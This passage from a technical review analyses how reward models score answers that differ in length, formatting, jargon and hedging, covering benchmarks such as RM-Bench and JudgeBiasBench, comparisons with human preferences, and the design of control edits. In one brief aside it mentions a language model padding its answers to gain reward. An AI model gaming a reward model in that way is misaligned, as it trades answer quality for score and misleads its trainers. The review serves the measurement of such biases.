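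| Plain | 0 | −1 |
| Hedged | −0.16 | −0.36 |

A penalty on a hedged correct answer is therefore justified when the reward model can identify the answer as correct, because someone who reads "I'm not entirely sure" may waste time looking it up. But the penalty should be small compared with the gap between a right answer and a wrong one stated plainly. Here it is 0.16 out of 1.

Often the reward model can't tell for certain. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected gain from adding the hedge is

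$$(1-p)(1-c^2) - p(1-c)^2 = (1-c)(1+c-2p)$$

The first term is the gain if the answer is wrong, and the second is the loss if it is right. With c at 0.6, the hedge loses 0.16 when the answer is certainly right, makes no difference when p is 0.8, and gains 0.24 when p is 0.5. In general, the break-even value of p is (1 + c)/2, halfway between the confidence the hedge conveys and certainty. Another scoring rule could change that value, but hedging should always become less worthwhile as p rises.

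Fein and colleagues looked for this pattern by separating the questions whose unhedged answers a reward model had ranked correctly from those it had ranked wrongly. The penalty for hedging should be smaller in the second group, because the model is less able to judge those answers. For most of the newer models the difference was slight. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 99.7 per cent of the questions it had ranked correctly and 98.6 per cent of those it had ranked wrongly. AllenAI's model showed the largest difference, on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6 and 23.5 per cent.

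Even a difference like that is hard to interpret. A question enters the second group because its plain correct answer scored low, and an unusually low score also makes that answer more likely to score below its hedged version. The groups could therefore differ somewhat even if the effect of hedging on the reward model's scores had nothing to do with uncertainty.

In another test, they appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label scored best. They then correlated that label with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. The rank correlation was close to zero for DeBERTa and 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest of the five. So Skywork-Llama-8B's scores carry some information about which questions it gets right, even though it penalizes the hedged sentence almost every time.

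A language model in training usually can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, so whether hedging helps it depends on the average reward. Let a be the points it loses by hedging a right answer, b the points it gains by hedging a wrong one, and p the probability that its answer is right. Hedging raises the average reward when p is below b/(a + b), which is 0.8 with the figures in the table. If b is negative, hedging loses points at every value of p. The tested reward models mostly scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged one, which suggests that b is negative for them. This is a worse fault than the penalty on hedged right answers, because reducing that penalty alone would never make hedging raise the average reward.

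### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes long wrong answers, which the arithmetic test lacks. It has about 1,300 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

In mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used known solutions or automatic tests to find a right one and a wrong one. In chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators confirmed that the originals were correct and the edited versions contained the errors. In safety, the right response is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless prompts that sound alarming.

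GPT-4o first wrote detailed, formatted answers. The researchers then had it remove the formatting to make the plain detailed version, and summarize that version to make the concise one. The correct chat answers average 40 tokens when concise, 351 when detailed and 423 with formatting. The relative differences are smaller in mathematics, where the averages are 319, 500 and 720.

In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

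Comparing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the right answer is more elaborate in style, "normal" the three in which the styles match, and "hard" the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. Guessing would give 50 per cent in each. The table combines results from Liu, Yao and colleagues with later ones from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

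| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average in 2024, at 70.1 per cent, but scored below chance on the hard comparisons. Scores have since risen. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8 per cent for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B.

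Higher hard accuracy can come from a weaker response to style or from a better ability to tell right from wrong. From the 2024 Skywork model to the 8B Qwen model in the table, normal accuracy rose by 11 points and the gap between normal and hard accuracy shrank from 28 points to 16, so both probably contributed. By contrast, the debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) made a reward model less responsive to style without making it much better at judging content. It raised hard accuracy from 42.4 to 52.6 per cent, lowered easy accuracy from 87.6 to 82.0, and hardly changed normal accuracy.

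Hard accuracy also doesn't detect overcorrection. A reward model that always chose the less elaborate answer would get every hard comparison right and every easy one wrong. SOLAR shows a mild form of this. Among the 20 models with the best averages in 2024, it had by far the highest hard accuracy, but its easy accuracy was 12 points lower. A developer who tracked only hard accuracy could mistake a new bias toward brevity for progress, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy better indicates the direction of the bias.

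Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B still favors elaborate answers by that measure, scoring 91.9 per cent on the easy comparisons and 70.1 on the hard ones, but it penalized verbosity in the arithmetic test by Fein and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the edits differ. RM-Bench makes short answers by summarizing full ones, which can remove useful steps, while the arithmetic test makes long answers by padding already complete solutions. A reward model could favor length until the answer is complete and penalize it after that. Formatting also matters, since two of the three comparisons at each difficulty level involve a formatted answer.

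### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, edit both responses in each pair. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 possible biases, including length and assertiveness. For each bias, they sample 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which people chose between two responses. The language model Gemini-2.0-Flash then adds the feature being tested to the rejected response and weakens or removes it in the chosen one, so the worse response becomes longer or sounds more certain, while the better one becomes shorter or sounds less certain. One of their illustrations pairs "0.9 is greater than 0.11" with "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9."

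The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, compare the edited responses, and discarded every pair in which its preference no longer matched the human one. This left 291 pairs for length and 351 for assertiveness. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 16 pairs from each set and found that the better response was still better in all the length pairs and in 15 of the assertiveness pairs.

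The benchmark reports a flip rate, the share of initially correct choices that become wrong after the edits:

| Reward model | Length | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| AllenAI's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model | 38.2% | 20.7% |

Some flips would occur without any bias, because rewriting changes scores a little and some pairs are nearly tied. Zhou, Huang and colleagues therefore also count flips from wrong to right. Across the nine biases that apply to reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had 288 flips to the wrong answer and 243 to the right one, so the edits barely changed its overall accuracy. AllenAI's model had 588 and 161, which lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

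AllenAI's model also had the largest penalty for verbosity in the arithmetic test, yet here the edits often flipped its preference to the longer, worse response. The rewriting may explain the difference, since it can remove useful content from the better response and add some to the worse one, whereas the concise arithmetic solutions were already complete. The filter only requires that the better response remain better, so the gap in quality may have narrowed. Calling a reward model biased towards or against length based on either test alone would be misleading.

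The penalty for hedging also looks much smaller on JudgeBiasBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B flipped its preference in 6.3 per cent of the assertiveness pairs, but its accuracy fell by 27.1 points when Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answer. JudgeBiasBench softens a few phrases in a long response, which is a much weaker edit than adding a hedge that takes up most of a one-line answer.

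Editing both responses makes the test demanding but doesn't show which edit caused a flip. The reward model might have penalized the caution in the better response or rewarded the certainty in the worse one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests language models as judges on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by making wrong answers more assertive and degrading correct ones. Scoring each edited response against its own original would separate the two effects with little extra work.

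Many reward models still do poorly on these benchmarks. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*BiasReducer*, 2026) tested five and found an average accuracy of 52.5 per cent on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench and 67.0 per cent on JudgeBiasBench. Adjusting each model's final layer raised these averages to 60.8 and 73.9 per cent. The RM-Bench gain could partly reflect a new preference for brevity, however, because the average excludes the easy comparisons.

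### Open-ended writing

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. To build the chat part of RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues started with 805 prompts, removed 286 that did not depend on factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?", and kept fewer than 200 after checking the answers. The right length for a condolence letter or a travel plan depends on the reader, and advice such as "you might enjoy the coast more" is hedged but can't be marked right or wrong. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover only tasks with verifiable answers.

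A reward model that passes a test on answers known to be right or wrong can still have a length bias that matters elsewhere. Suppose right answers usually score 2 points more than wrong ones and padding adds 0.5. Padding would rarely lift a wrong answer above a right one, so the test would show almost no effect. But if two good essays differ by only 0.2 points, adding the same padding to the lower-scoring one would put it ahead.

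JudgeBiasBench uses human preferences instead of an answer key, which lets it include open-ended requests. An "error" then means that the reward model disagreed with an annotator, who may also be swayed by length or confident wording.

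## Comparing the reward model's reaction with people's

A travel plan has no answer key, but people can compare two versions of one. This suggests a second standard for reward models, where a score shift is a fault only if people who see the same pair would disagree with it. If padding lowers the score and most readers also prefer the unpadded version, the lower score is appropriate. The comparison is fair even when the edit changes more than its target, because people see the other changes too, such as facts added to a lengthened answer. But if their choices differ from the reward model's, the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference.

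### The measurements by Bharadwaj and colleagues

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 queries for each feature and made the pairs by double rewriting. GPT-4o wrote both the original answers and the rewrites.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human verdict. The raters were paid participants recruited through Prolific, except on the pairs that tested vagueness. Those queries required knowledge of language-technology research, so the researchers judged the pairs themselves, which is a weakness because they knew what they were testing for. They compared the human verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and of three language models acting as judges.

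They report the preference rate, which they call "skew", and a disagreement rate, which they call "miscalibration". The disagreement rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here m is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and h is defined the same way for the human majority.

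| Feature | Reward models' preference rate | People's preference rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |

The average disagreement rate was 39.4 per cent. The limit for length follows from this average and the other four figures. A test needs both measures. For sycophancy, for example, the reward models preferred the agreeable version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs.

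The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, whereas people preferred it in about half.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two responses correlated with which response was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, meaning that people slightly tended to choose the response with less of a feature, while the reward model tended to choose the one with more. These averages are weak evidence about length alone.

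People's choices between unedited responses can be a poor guide to how they react to a feature. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the response with jargon in 54.4 per cent of the pairs where only one response used it. In the edited pairs, people preferred the version with jargon only 20.9 per cent of the time. The unedited responses with jargon probably had other merits.

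### How far to trust the length figures

With 100 pairs, a preference rate of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The researchers dropped pairs with ties or fully split votes, which left 89 pairs for length. The 95 per cent interval for the reward models therefore runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, so they may have had almost no preference for length. Averaging four reward models doesn't narrow the interval much, because they scored the same answers and learned from the same data. The evidence for the 26-point gap between the reward models and people is stronger. Even if the two errors are independent, the interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 41 points.

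The verdicts on individual pairs are much less reliable. The paper measures agreement between raters by scoring a unanimous vote as 100 per cent and a two-to-one vote as 67 per cent. The average for length was 71.9 per cent. Three raters choosing between the two answers at random would average 75 per cent, or about 71 per cent if they also picked "tie" a third of the time. The raters leaned towards shorter answers overall but barely agreed on which pairs were exceptions.

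Because these verdicts are noisy, any model will often disagree with them. A rule that always picked the shorter version would have disagreed with the majority in 33.7 per cent of the length pairs, not far below the reward models' rate of up to 44 per cent. For jargon, a rule that always picked the plainer version would have disagreed in 20.9 per cent of pairs, while the reward models disagreed in more than 50 per cent. The evidence of a fault in the reward models is therefore stronger for jargon than for length.

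The length pairs also test more than padding. In the paper's example about exercise, the longer version adds facts and technical wording. People might like the facts but dislike the wording. If they disliked the wording, the reward models may be failing to penalize jargon rather than overrating length. Pairs in which the longer version only restates the shorter one would help separate these two explanations.

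The vagueness results don't extend to hedges, since an answer can be vague without expressing any doubt.

The results may not apply to newer reward models either, since Fein and colleagues found that some of them penalize verbosity. Comparing scores with human preferences can reveal that fault too. If people prefer the longer version in 34 per cent of pairs, a reward model that scores it higher in 5 per cent has overcorrected. The right target is people's rate, which may differ from 50 per cent. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, acknowledges that human preference may depend on length.

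### Other comparisons of long and short answers

In other studies, people preferred longer answers. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words and again in about 50. Judges compared these and ten other kinds of answer, some with deliberate errors. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings implies how often one side should win:

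| Judge | Correct, about 100 words | Correct, about 50 words | Implied win rate of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 1091 | 970 | 67% |
| Experts | 1162 | 1029 | 68% |
| Claude-1 | 1320 | 1052 | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 1482 | 1096 | 90% |

The experts had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, and they judged only 200 comparisons across all 12 kinds of answer. GPT-4 wrote the short answers separately instead of cutting down the long ones, so the short ones probably contained less advice. Even so, the crowdworkers' preference for length seems excessive. They rated long answers with several major factual errors at 1025, above the short correct ones, while the experts rated the same long answers at 892, well below the short correct ones.

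*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested practicing lawyers on pairs of legal drafts that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better draft was nearly always longer. The researchers then kept the better draft and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the better draft by about as much as the old version had been shorter. Twelve lawyers who had already judged the original pairs judged 300 of the new ones. The better draft's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

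Suppose that being longer helps a draft by L percentage points, being shorter hurts it by the same amount, and its other advantages are worth Q. Then

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length would account for about two-thirds of the better draft's original advantage, with a 95 per cent interval for L of 5.7 to 20.5 points. But a model that has to write a longer draft may add useful analysis, and this calculation credits any such improvement to length. The size of the difference in length also seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, the better draft won 64.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7 per cent in the quarter with the largest.

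Studies of unedited responses suggest that people prefer longer responses only up to a point. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. In *Cheems* (2025), which covers Chinese reward models, people tended to favor the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, found that people slightly preferred longer responses, but less so once the difference passed 100 words. People in that study favored longer responses slightly more than the language-model judges did, whereas Wu and Aji found the opposite.

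One possible explanation for most of these results is that people like extra words that add content and dislike padding. To test this, researchers would need to show the same people answers lengthened in each way.

### People's reactions to hedges

The evidence on hedges is weaker. Zhou and colleagues found that annotators disliked hedges, but their finding comes from comparisons of different texts, not edited pairs.

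*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* includes a test closer to a paired edit. The researchers took 100 answers in plain, strengthened and hedged versions and gave each set to three people, along with the questions and reference answers. People correctly judged whether an answer was right 87.3 per cent of the time for both the plain and strengthened versions and 87.0 per cent for the hedged ones. About 85 per cent of the benchmark's answers are correct, so people who habitually rejected hedged answers would have scored much lower on them. However, 100 answers are too few to detect a drop of a few points. People can evidently ignore a hedge when they can see the reference answer, but this doesn't show which version they would prefer.

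Caution seems to lower ratings more when people rate overall quality. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive in their answers. Crowdworkers gave the cautious answers the lowest ratings of the five styles in the study. Tone may not be the only reason, because the models wrote new answers for each style and the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent.

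Other crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing an error were:

| Style | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. A reward model that matched these crowdworkers' judgments would often give high scores to assertive answers that contain errors.

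### Is majority preference the right standard?

There is a good case for using people's preferences to judge length, because readers can tell when an answer wastes their time. But their tastes differ. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on more than 100,000 human comparisons of AI models, found that attempts to predict people's preferences levelled off at 66 per cent accuracy.

A majority verdict treats a 51-to-49 split the same as a 95-to-5 split, although these correspond to score gaps of 0.04 and 2.9 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparing the reward model's score gap with the share of people who prefer each version would be more informative, but it would need many more than three raters per pair.

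The objection is more serious for hedging, because people may dislike a hedge that helps them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues on answers from a language model used for search. Users who saw hedges in the first person got more answers right themselves, but they trusted the model less and were less inclined to act on its output. However, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which appropriate expressions of uncertainty increased trust and satisfaction as well as task performance.

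When preference and accuracy conflict, the preference standard can rank the better reward model lower. Suppose a test contains 100 wrong answers, each in a plain and a hedged version, and most people prefer the plain version in 70 of the pairs. A reward model that always scores the plain version higher has a disagreement rate of 30 per cent, while one that always scores the hedged version higher has a rate of 70 per cent, even though the hedge is always justified because the answers are wrong.

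Expert raters don't fully solve this problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question and also rated both. In 45.3 per cent of the votes with a rating for handling uncertainty, the preferred answer scored no higher on that rating than the other answer. It scored lower in only 4.0 per cent, so most of the 45.3 per cent were ties on a five-point scale, which suggests indifference more than a preference for overconfidence. In 19.8 per cent of all comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety-related rating. The preferred answers also tended to be longer, but nobody edited the answers to vary length alone, so length may not have been the reason.

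Researchers can also test hedging by measuring what people do with an answer instead of which version they like. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) did this in an experiment with people working with an AI system. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where the system was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59 to 34 per cent. Acceptance of the correct turns, which had no hedges, fell from 79 to 74 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

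The benefit was less clear when the system hedged according to its own uncertainty. Of the 42 turns it hedged, 13 were correct. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the wrong turns it hedged and by 18.4 points on correct turns overall, but neither drop was statistically significant. A test of reward models based on people's decisions would need hedges on both right and wrong answers, because a hedge that improves decisions about wrong answers can also make people reject right ones.

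## Changes beyond length or hedging

When readers prefer the short version of an answer and a reward model scores the long one higher, the reward model may overvalue length or something that came with the extra words, such as a list or a few new facts. Such differences are off-target changes. They bias the estimated effect of the edit when they affect the score and mostly go in the same direction. If lengthening adds 0.4 facts per answer on average and the reward model gives 0.5 points per fact, the estimated effect of length is 0.2 points too high. Typos that appear equally often in both versions add noise but no bias.

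Some off-target changes are easy to miss. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared sentences containing a female pronoun with versions containing a gender-neutral one. In 34 of the 240 pairs, the swap to "they" also changed "was" to "were". ArmoRM preferred the neutral version in 71 per cent of those pairs and 50 per cent of the rest. For a Skywork model, the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. The verb change apparently raised the preference rate for the neutral version by about 20 percentage points.

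### Padding and truncation

Anything that lowers the score of a shortened answer raises the estimated effect of length. The directions of effect described below assume that the reward model gives higher scores for facts, sound reasoning and concise wording.

| Edit | Off-target change | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | New facts or examples | Too high |
| Padding | Repetition, or fewer facts per word | Too low |
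| Padding | New headings or lists | Usually too high |
| Padding | Breaking an instruction, such as a word limit | Too low |
| Truncation | Lost facts or steps of reasoning | Too high |
| Truncation | Lost ending | Too high |
| Truncation | Lost repetition or lost mistakes | Too low |

Padding and truncation can therefore give opposite results for a reward model whose scores don't depend on length. Suppose the model deducts 0.3 points for repetition and 0.6 for a missing step of reasoning. Padding an answer by repeating it lowers the score by 0.3, which looks like a penalty for length. Cutting out the step lowers the score by 0.6, which looks like a reward for length. Disagreement like this is a useful warning that the edits changed more than length, but agreement is less reassuring, because any facts that padding adds or truncation removes push the estimated effect of length up.

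Cutting off the end of a response can change more than its length. An explanation of a tax rule that stops before the exceptions may be wrong as well as short, and a lower reward-model score would then be justified.

Formatting is the easiest of these changes to remove. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more structured version about nine times in ten, so a few new bullet points could outweigh a small effect of length. Removing the formatting from both versions before scoring prevents this, but the result then applies only to plain text.

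### Length and information

New information is harder to remove, because longer answers normally contain more of it. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of a response z to a prompt x into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

D is desirability, the probability that a judge accepts the response. It depends on correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the response. It grows with length and is estimated with a measure of entropy.

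In the main experiments, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 answered the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a test set of everyday requests, and also judged the answers. Repeating an answer three times left its information mass unchanged, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers written under an instruction to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly beat the originals 65.8 per cent of the time, while those limited to the most crucial points won 16.0 per cent. This judge seemed to reward added content and penalise repetition. Llama-3-8B, a much weaker judge, gave the repeated answers a significantly higher win rate, so extra words alone may raise win rates with some judges.

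Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the prompts within set word ranges, and compared the results with its original answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average words | Information mass | Information mass per 100 words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 249 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 414 | 117 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 435 | 80 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 447 | 63 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 456 | 50 | 67.0% |

The word count rises more than sixfold while the information mass rises by about a quarter. Between 708 and 913 words, the information mass still grows but the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for instance less consistency. That is plausible, but they did not measure desirability separately for these answers. If a researcher infers desirability from the part of the win rate that information mass doesn't explain, the split between desirability and information mass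 can fit any result. The entropy figure also can't show whether the added content is true or relevant.

The table does show why an experimenter can't change length and keep everything else the same. If an answer has five facts in 100 words, a 200-word version can have five facts at half the density or ten at the same density. "Holding content fixed" means keeping the five facts, so the estimate includes the effect of lower density on the reward model's score. Developers often want an estimate that includes this effect, because a language model that pads its answers to gain reward also lowers their density. An experimenter who keeps the density constant instead measures the combined effect of more words and more facts.

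Hu and colleagues scored the concise, original and detailed answers with ten reward models, all of which gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. They call this length bias, but the longer answers also contained more information, so a reward model that scored only information would rank them the same way. For nine of the ten models, scores fell more from original to concise than they rose from original to detailed. That would happen if the concise answers had lost content that the questions needed, but the concise instruction may also just have changed length more than the detailed one did.

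Matching lengths removes only part of the problem. Another comparison paired each answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word range. People chose the concise answers 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 10.8 per cent against the original references. The concise answers still lost most comparisons, perhaps because the instruction had removed useful detail, or because they were shorter than the references even within the range.

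### What else a hedge changes

A hedge inside a claim, such as "may" in "the drug may reduce the risk", weakens what the answer asserts. If the unhedged claim is true, the hedge makes the answer less informative, which biases the estimated effect of hedging downward. If the unhedged claim is an exaggeration, the hedge makes the answer more accurate, which biases the estimate upward. Hedges such as "I think" leave the claim unchanged, so they are better suited to measuring the effect of lower commitment alone.

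Rewriting for caution can also add content. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, had a language model rewrite executives' presentations to sound more uncertain and to highlight market challenges and operational risks, while keeping the figures unchanged. Presentations edited this way give listeners more reasons to worry as well as more cautious wording. In a reward-model test, useful caveats added this way would raise the hedged version's score and make the penalty for hedging look too small.

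Tone can bias the estimate in either direction, because the same phrase may sound modest or evasive. An opening hedge can also make an answer look like a refusal, since "I'm not sure" often begins replies that never answer the question. A reward model that has learned to penalize needless refusals might lower the score for this resemblance, which would make the estimate too negative on harmless questions. On harmful requests, where refusing is right, the bias would go the other way. A simple test is to move the hedge to the end, as in "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott, I think". If the penalty mostly disappears, the cause could be the resemblance to a refusal or the change of position itself.

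### Separating a hedge from its length

"I'm not sure, but" adds four words to every answer. Let η be the effect of the hedge itself and β the effect of each added word. If both effects are constant, the shift is

$$d = \eta + 4\beta$$

in every pair. Suppose the average shift is −0.8. The hedge could account for all of it, with β at zero. It could also account for −0.6, with each word lowering the score by 0.05, or for −1.0, with each word raising it by 0.05. Regressing the shift on the number of added words can't decide between these explanations, because that number never varies. More answers would not help.

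The pronoun test by Ghazaryan and Dönmez has the same structure. Swapping a pronoun changes length by a constant, so their regression can't separate length from gender. This doesn't matter in their test because the three versions of each sentence have the same number of tokens, whereas a hedge placed in front of an answer always adds tokens.

In another of their tests, reward models chose between a stereotypical sentence and an unrelated one, and the difference in length varied from pair to pair. A regression could then estimate the preference at equal length:

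$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta L$$

P is the probability that the model prefers the unrelated sentence, ΔL is the difference in tokens, and β₀ is the log-odds when the lengths are equal. For one Skywork model, the raw log-odds were −1.90, and adjusting for length gave −1.92. Replacing each unrelated sentence with another of almost exactly matching length gave −2.16. Length therefore couldn't explain why the model preferred the stereotypical sentence.

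Using hedges of different lengths would make such a regression possible for hedging, but longer hedges also tend to express more doubt. It is better to control the length when writing the edit. The simplest way is to compare the hedge with a neutral opening of equal length, such as "To answer the question,". With invented scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott. | 2.0 |
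| To answer the question, the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott. | 1.7 |
| I'm not sure, but the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott. | 1.2 |

The hedge appears to lower the score by 0.8 points, but putting any four words in front of the answer lowers it by 0.3. The remaining 0.5 is the estimated effect of the hedge. The two openings should have the same number of tokens under the reward model's tokenizer, as well as the same number of words. Several neutral openings are better than one, because a reward model may give low scores to a particular phrase.

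Replacing a word can add a hedge without an opening phrase. "The bridge will close on Friday" and "The bridge may close on Friday" have the same length and format, but "may" changes the claim itself.

A two-by-two design measures both features and shows whether they interact. The experimenter writes each answer at two lengths, with and without a hedge, and adds a neutral phrase to the plain versions so that both answers in a row have equal length. Again with invented scores:

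| Length | Plain | Hedged | Effect of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 120 words | 2.3 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Effect of length | +0.3 | +0.7 | |

The hedge lowers the score by an average of 0.4 across the two lengths, and the extra 60 words raise it by an average of 0.5 across plain and hedged answers. The hedge lowers the score by 0.6 in the short answers but by 0.2 in the long ones, perhaps because it makes up a smaller part of them. An experimenter who compared only the short plain answer with the long hedged one would see the score rise by 0.1 and might conclude that hedging does not lower it.

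### Control edits

A neutral opening is a control edit, one of similar size that doesn't change the target feature. Yang and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* that tests of language models need such a control because every edit to a text also changes its wording in incidental ways. If control edits change a model's output as much as the targeted edit does, the experimenter can't attribute the targeted edit's effect to the intended feature.

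Their opening example uses 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter. Swapping the gender changed a small DeepSeek model's answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1 per cent, so the first figure alone is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

Their main control is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the edit under test. The size of the paraphrase affects the result. On one medical question, a Llama model changed its answer in 6 per cent of cases when the paraphrase altered 5 per cent of the tokens, and in 14 per cent when it altered 60 per cent.

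They then revisited a study in which language models read 100 patient descriptions and answered three questions about care, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain wording such as "maybe" and "I think", or added colorful language. Using two Llama models and five measures of change, they ran 120 tests comparing the edits with the paraphrase control. The edit had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing in only five tests, all of which involved colorful language and the smaller model.

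Whether the hedging edit had a significant effect depended on the control. It had a significant effect on all three questions for both models when compared with repeated answers to the unedited description. It also had significant effects when compared with adding one irrelevant sentence, but that sentence changed far fewer tokens. It had no significant effect when compared with the paraphrases. On one question, the larger model changed its answer 10 percentage points less often after the hedging edit than after the paraphrase.

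These results don't show that hedges leave reward scores unchanged, because the hedges were in the patient's description and the models chose answers rather than scoring them. With only 100 descriptions, the test could also have missed a real effect. Paraphrases that alter the meaning make the control too strict. But the uncertain versions changed a median of 57 per cent of the tokens, while most paraphrases meant to change more than 20 per cent changed less than intended, which makes the control too lenient.

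Most of the measures also ignored whether an edit raised or lowered the score. They would give the same result for a hedge that lowers every reward score by 0.3 and a paraphrase that raises half of the scores by 0.3 and lowers the other half by the same amount.

Yang and colleagues had models classify short biographies as those of professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed one Qwen model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the signed comparison revealed a consistent bias, with female biographies lowering the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 relative to the paraphrase.

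For a reward model, the experimenter can subtract the average shift caused by the control edit from the average shift caused by the hedging edit:

| Version | Mean score | Shift from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | |
| Paraphrased without a hedge | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Rewritten with a hedge | 1.3 | −0.7 |

The corrected effect is −0.7 − (−0.2) = −0.5. This equals the hedged version's score minus the paraphrased version's, 1.3 − 1.8, because the original's score cancels, much as it does in double rewriting. The standard error should be calculated from this difference for each response.

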